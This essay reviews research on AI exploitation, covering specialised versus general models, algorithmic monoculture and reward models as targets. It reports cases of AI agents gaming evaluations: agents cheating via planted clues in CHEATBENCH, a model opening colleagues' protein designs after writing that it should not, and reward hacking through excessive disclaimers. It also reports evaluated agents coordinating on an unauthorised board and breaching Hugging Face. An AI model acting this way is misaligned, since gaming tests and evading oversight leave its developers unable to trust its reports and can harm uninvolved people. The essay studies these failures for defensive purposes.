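El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that AI systems should be specialised because this makes them safer. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, and specialised if it offers only a few, however complicated it is inside. A language model fine-tuned on mathematics is still general by their definition if it responds to any request, so its failures do not count against their argument.

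They see the main advantage of a specialised component as being that a developer can say exactly what it should do, test it separately, and sometimes prove that it works. Their example is SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Because it does only this, experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and virtually all complex modern software relies on it.

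A component with one job also needs few privileges. A model that only translates text doesn't need access to the internet or a user's files, so an attacker who takes control of it can do limited harm. General models tend to accept long and varied inputs, which gives attackers more ways to manipulate them. Their training data is also so mixed that malicious examples in it are hard to spot. If a system consists of separate components, its owner can run several independently built versions of each, so that one flaw doesn't disable every version.

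One statistical argument for generality is based on Stein's paradox. Someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities can reduce the total expected error by using all the data together, instead of estimating each quantity from its own data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this result does not account for the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. If one source is poisoned, pooling the data spreads the damage to every estimate.

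The claim that more parameters bring more vulnerability fits the studies of poisoning, but not the attacks on Qwen2.5, where the larger models were somewhat harder to break. It is also in tension with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that a model needs more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than just to fit it.

KataGo only plays Go and has a small attack surface, yet people who know the right trick can beat it. A program can easily check whether a move is legal and who has won, but nobody has a practical test that proves a move is good, so a precise description of the task does not guarantee good play. Specialisation does limit the damage, since the worst KataGo can do is lose a game.

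The chess experiment supports El-Mhamdi and colleagues more directly. The detector had one task and worked best when its only power was to expel. It identified imposters better than the much larger Gemini model, which missed 61% of them. The detector scored about 0.62 and Gemini about 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed imposters and false accusations lower the score, though they may not have judged the same games.

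But a simpler specialised detector, which relied on pairs of words, scored 0.99 on imposter strategies like those it had trained on and 0.02 after the imposters evolved to evade it. To address this, Le Mercier and colleagues made their best detector adaptive. It was also specialised in detecting imposters, but they trained it to adjust to a new strategy from 20 labelled examples. This improved its performance on 43 of 62 new strategies, compared with 20 of 62 for the same model with ordinary training.

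El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that specialisation has limits. An object fitted too closely to one purpose can fail outside its usual setting, and many important tasks, such as translation, drafting emails and recommending content, are extremely hard to specify. When developers can't prove that a model does its job correctly, they can still restrict what it has access to, but somebody has to check its output. For example, a model that can only write replies to emails could still spread a malicious message if another program sends those replies automatically.

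## Applying the evidence to AI risk

Exploitation could make AI dangerous in at least three ways. AI models could be a weak point that many services share, they could exploit the systems developers use to train and test them, or they could exploit society more widely. The evidence from forests, microbes, markets and Go is relevant to all three, but most of it concerns exploiters much less flexible than an advanced AI system might be.

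### Services that depend on a few similar models

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they share its weaknesses, so one shock could make them all fail together, just as most American corn in 1970 was susceptible to the same fungus. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a shock.

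In the model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same group. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 300, 200 and 100 to either firm. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate in its ranking. A firm can rank the candidates itself, which puts the best one first 57% of the time, or use an algorithm, which does so 60% of the time. Firms that do their own ranking make independent mistakes, whereas firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking. Assume also that a ranking becomes steadily less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A firm's average gain is then as follows:

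| | Other firm makes its own list | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes its own list | 224.1 | 222.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 227.7 | 223.6 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm whatever the other does, but if both use it, both end up worse off than if neither had, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A mistake in a shared list misleads both firms, while a second, independent list gives an overlooked candidate another chance. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% when they don't. The harm is small, and a much more accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off.

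Separate judgments help only if their mistakes differ, and AI models often make the same ones. A group of N forecasters is worth roughly

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents that run on the same model, so ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%).

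Using different models helps less than one might hope because their answers can be strongly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, thirty answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that above 1.7. On 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three older models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

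Improving models may not stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models with the same developer or architecture. Even two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

But models can make correlated errors without sharing a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on which models and questions researchers include, and on how much agreement researchers would expect from independent models. Suppose every model gets 10% of easy questions and 90% of hard questions wrong, and half the questions are hard. Any two models' errors will then have a correlation of 0.64, even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

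A majority vote among models will fail on the hard questions whatever the cause of the correlation. The cause matters more for security, because an attacker needs a shared weakness that they can trigger. Attacks developed on one Go program or language model worked much less often on others, so correlations on ordinary questions may overstate how many different models one attack could defeat. Services built on the same model have much less protection.

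Raghavan himself now thinks that critics of monoculture have overstated the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider the common objection that an applicant whom a shared algorithm rates poorly will never find work. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm may change who goes without work but not how many people do.

They also argue that a shared algorithm can combine many sources of information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms chose best when they shared the average of their independent estimates, less well when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all shared a single estimate of each candidate. Building the average may be too expensive in practice, though firms have a reason to seek information that their rivals lack. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a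 limit on how much a hiring market can lose when firms act in their own interest, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more persuasive. If the best option happens to produce bad results early on, everyone who learns from the same record may stop trying it. Groups with separate records are less likely to all make that mistake, and in the simulations, society was more likely to identify the best option when there were more groups.

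These replies are convincing about everyday hiring but less so about attacks. The number of jobs limits how many people a biased algorithm can exclude, whereas nothing similar limits how many hospitals can fail at once if they share a vulnerable model. An average of five algorithms is harder to game than a single algorithm, since fooling one moves the average only a fifth as far. But if everybody depends on the same software to calculate that average, a fault in that software could affect them all, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage.

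### Reward models and tests as targets

Developers often use one AI system to train another. For example, a reward model learns from people's ratings to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to earn higher scores. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argued that such helper systems are likely to fail. FAR.AI is a nonprofit research organisation whose staff took part in the attacks on KataGo.

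Its argument starts from the observation that, to its researchers' knowledge, no machine learning system with a difficult task had ever withstood a well-resourced attacker. A reward model is such a system, and the model in training is in effect its attacker, because training favours whatever raises the score, whether that is a better answer or one that the reward model overrates.

This doesn't require the model in training to intend anything. Suppose one answer in a thousand is nonsense that the reward model scores above every good answer. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will be nonsense about 1% of the time. With a thousand answers, that rises to 63%, and with ten thousand, to almost 100%. More search makes the result worse because it is more likely to find the flaw. FAR.AI notes that real reward models give high scores to some gibberish,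 so developers penalise models for moving too far from their original behaviour.

The risk depends on how developers use the helper. FAR.AI rated it high when the helper's scores train the main system, but low to medium when the main system learns by imitating examples or when the helper only checks the finished system. A single check gives the main system little opportunity to learn what fools the helper. However, developers are unlikely to abandon an expensive system after one failed check. If a flawed system has a 10% chance of passing each check, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and the developers' adjustments between them never fix the flaw.

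The best reply is that the overseer can adapt too. If people notice that a model is exploiting a reward model, they can correct the reward model and continue training. FAR.AI accepts this but warns that the exploit may develop faster than people can respond, or may fool them as well, as when a robot learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't. An overseer that keeps learning also gives an adversary a chance to poison its data.

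FAR.AI's researchers personally estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. By "solve" they meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They found some hope in the history of cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another until designers produced some that have resisted attack for decades. They were most enthusiastic about AI safety methods that would work even if some of the helper systems failed.

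Recent tests show how readily AI agents exploit weaknesses in the way people assess them. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CHEATBENCH*, gave nine agents difficult tasks in ten categories and planted clues to a way of cheating in most of them. In one task, an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken by looking at it, but the image's metadata pointed to a file with the answer. Trying to read the file counted as cheating, but noticing the clue did not. The table shows how often four of the agents cheated, including those with the lowest and highest averages.

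| Agent | Average over all categories | Mathematical research | Office work for clients | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 94% | 53% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 15% |

A developer who tested GPT-6 Astra only on software engineering would have thought it never cheated. A narrow test can therefore miss cheating even when the agent isn't trying to hide it.

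Telling agents not to cheat, or to do the work themselves, could greatly reduce cheating, but it was not a reliable defence. One agent cheated more after a reminder to do its own work. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then learned where a colleague's designs were stored. It wrote that it should not look at them, and opened the file in its next action.

Phan and colleagues also compared newer agents with two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older models found fewer of the clues and cheated less often when they did find one. This suggests that tests adequate for earlier models may fail as models become more capable, though the comparison covers only four kinds of task. The software that connects a model to its tools also affected how often it cheated. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its developer's software and 97% with a general-purpose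 alternative.

The researchers planted the opportunities to cheat, so these rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, or how easily they would find a flaw in a carefully secured test. An agent with a low score may also take other kinds of opportunities that the researchers did not plant.

A training run at Anthropic is closer to what FAR.AI predicted. According to Phan and colleagues, the agents learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, and to address reviewers their instructions had never mentioned. The agents had exploited a fixed reward, but people noticed, and Anthropic corrected the mistake by going back to an earlier version. It is harder to know how many exploits went unnoticed.

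### Whether society is hard to exploit

A reward model has one narrow job, but a society has millions of people and organisations that can respond to an attack in different ways. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this gives society considerable protection. They expect people to adopt AI gradually, over decades, which leaves time to adjust. They also think many of the best defences lie outside AI models. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whoever wrote it.

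Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that growing complexity makes society more fragile. If a system needs all of its parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − Fₙ)

A farm that depends on three things, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, has about a 3% chance of losing at least one. If it depends on a hundred such things, the chance is 63%. Manheim points out that a traditional farm needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, while a modern one may rely on satellites, computer chips and remote servers.

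Backups can reverse this result. If the modern farm has two independent suppliers for each of its hundred needs, the chance that any need goes unmet falls to about 1%. Manheim replies that backups are often less independent than they look. Carmakers had several suppliers of metallic paint, but discovered after the 2011 tsunami in Japan that all these suppliers bought pigment from the same factory. Technical backups are also often identical copies, unlike the different species that can fill the same role in an ecosystem.

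Manheim adds that companies will spend too little on resilience, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, even if its failure harms many others. Moderate spending may even increase the danger. If it makes failures rare without eliminating them, people will build more systems that depend on each other before anything goes wrong.

Manheim's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a complete collapse will become almost certain. He says it would be false if new technology began to favour resilience in every critical system, if resources became so abundant that resilience was easy to provide, or if weaknesses became easy to find in advance. AI might help with any of these, or it might add another shared dependency. The hypothesis is hard to test because it has no timescale. Manheim also acknowledges that well-designed computer networks are already an exception.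 The hypothesis concerns accidents more than adversaries, although an adversary could deliberately look for the shared supplier.

Manheim built on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. "By default" means in a world like ours, with limited policing, weak global government and people with many different motives.

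Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If he is right, having survived many new technologies provides limited reassurance. Even if one ball in a hundred were black, a civilisation would have about a 60% chance of drawing fifty without finding one. But the analogy does not establish whether AI, or anything AI might invent, is a black ball. It also treats the danger as a property of the technology, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would say that it depends on the defences a society has when the technology arrives.

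Another reason for optimism is that complex systems are hard to control. When a city builds roads to reduce congestion, new drivers may fill them, and an AI system that tried to steer an economy would probably also meet reactions it had not expected. But people trying to control AI face the same difficulty, as the unintended effects of the honesty reward show. An exploiter also may not need control. A thief can empty bank accounts without predicting what the economy will do next, and someone who only wants to cause damage may not mind unintended consequences.

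### What happened in 2026

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that a software maintainer had rejected an AI agent's malicious code. This is the sort of outside defence that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, but one rejection is little evidence of how well such defences work against repeated attempts. If maintainers reject 99% of malicious code, an agent that tries 300 projects has a 95% chance of at least one accepting it, unless an early rejection leads someone to warn the others.

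A month earlier, AI agents had broken into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Phan and colleagues report that OpenAI was evaluating the agents with reduced safeguards, and that they first compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently in large part to find out how the evaluation was scored.

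The breach is strong evidence that groups of agents can find and use weaknesses in a working organisation, and that an attempt to game a test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. It also shows some resilience, because Hugging Face recognised the attack before OpenAI knew its source. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Since the agents had reduced safeguards, the incident does not show how often ordinary agents would do this.

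AI can also influence people without breaking into anything. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is evidence against relying on human judgment as a last line of defence. But persuading individuals to donate is much easier than steering a society in which people consult one another and rival groups can use AI to argue the opposite.

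### Adversaries that search and adapt

Much of the evidence that networks resist exploitation involves exploiters that follow a fixed rule, such as the simulated cheats or the herder who always adds another cow. Monitoring and fines also work best when cheats are easy to identify and expect to stay. An AI agent that could operate under many names, or change its approach whenever someone noticed it, would weaken both conditions. A network's resistance to fixed-rule exploiters is therefore poor evidence that it would resist such an agent.

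The best evidence about adaptive exploiters is mixed. Evolving viruses died out in mixtures of bacteria with 48 types of immunity, but the Go adversary kept finding new ways to beat KataGo through nine rounds of defence. One reason for the difference is how much each exploiter gained from partial success. A virus that could overcome one type of immunity still died in most of the cells it entered, so it had little chance to acquire the next mutation. The Go adversary could lose millions of practice games and still build on whatever had brought it closer to winning.

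Adding a second, different defence multiplies an attacker's work if it has to beat both at once, but only adds to that work if it can beat them one at a time. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of beating each defence. An attacker that can tell when it has beaten the first and keep that progress needs about 2,000 attempts on average. An attacker that has to beat both in the same attempt, and learns nothing from beating only one, needs about a million.

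Agents like those in the Hugging Face breach can get more out of partial successes by sharing what they learn. Defenders can make partial successes less useful by limiting attempts, hiding which defence stopped an attack, and changing the remaining defences once an attacker has beaten one. They also need to avoid sharing a component between defences that lets an attacker bypass them all at once, as the bacteria's shared defensive machinery did.
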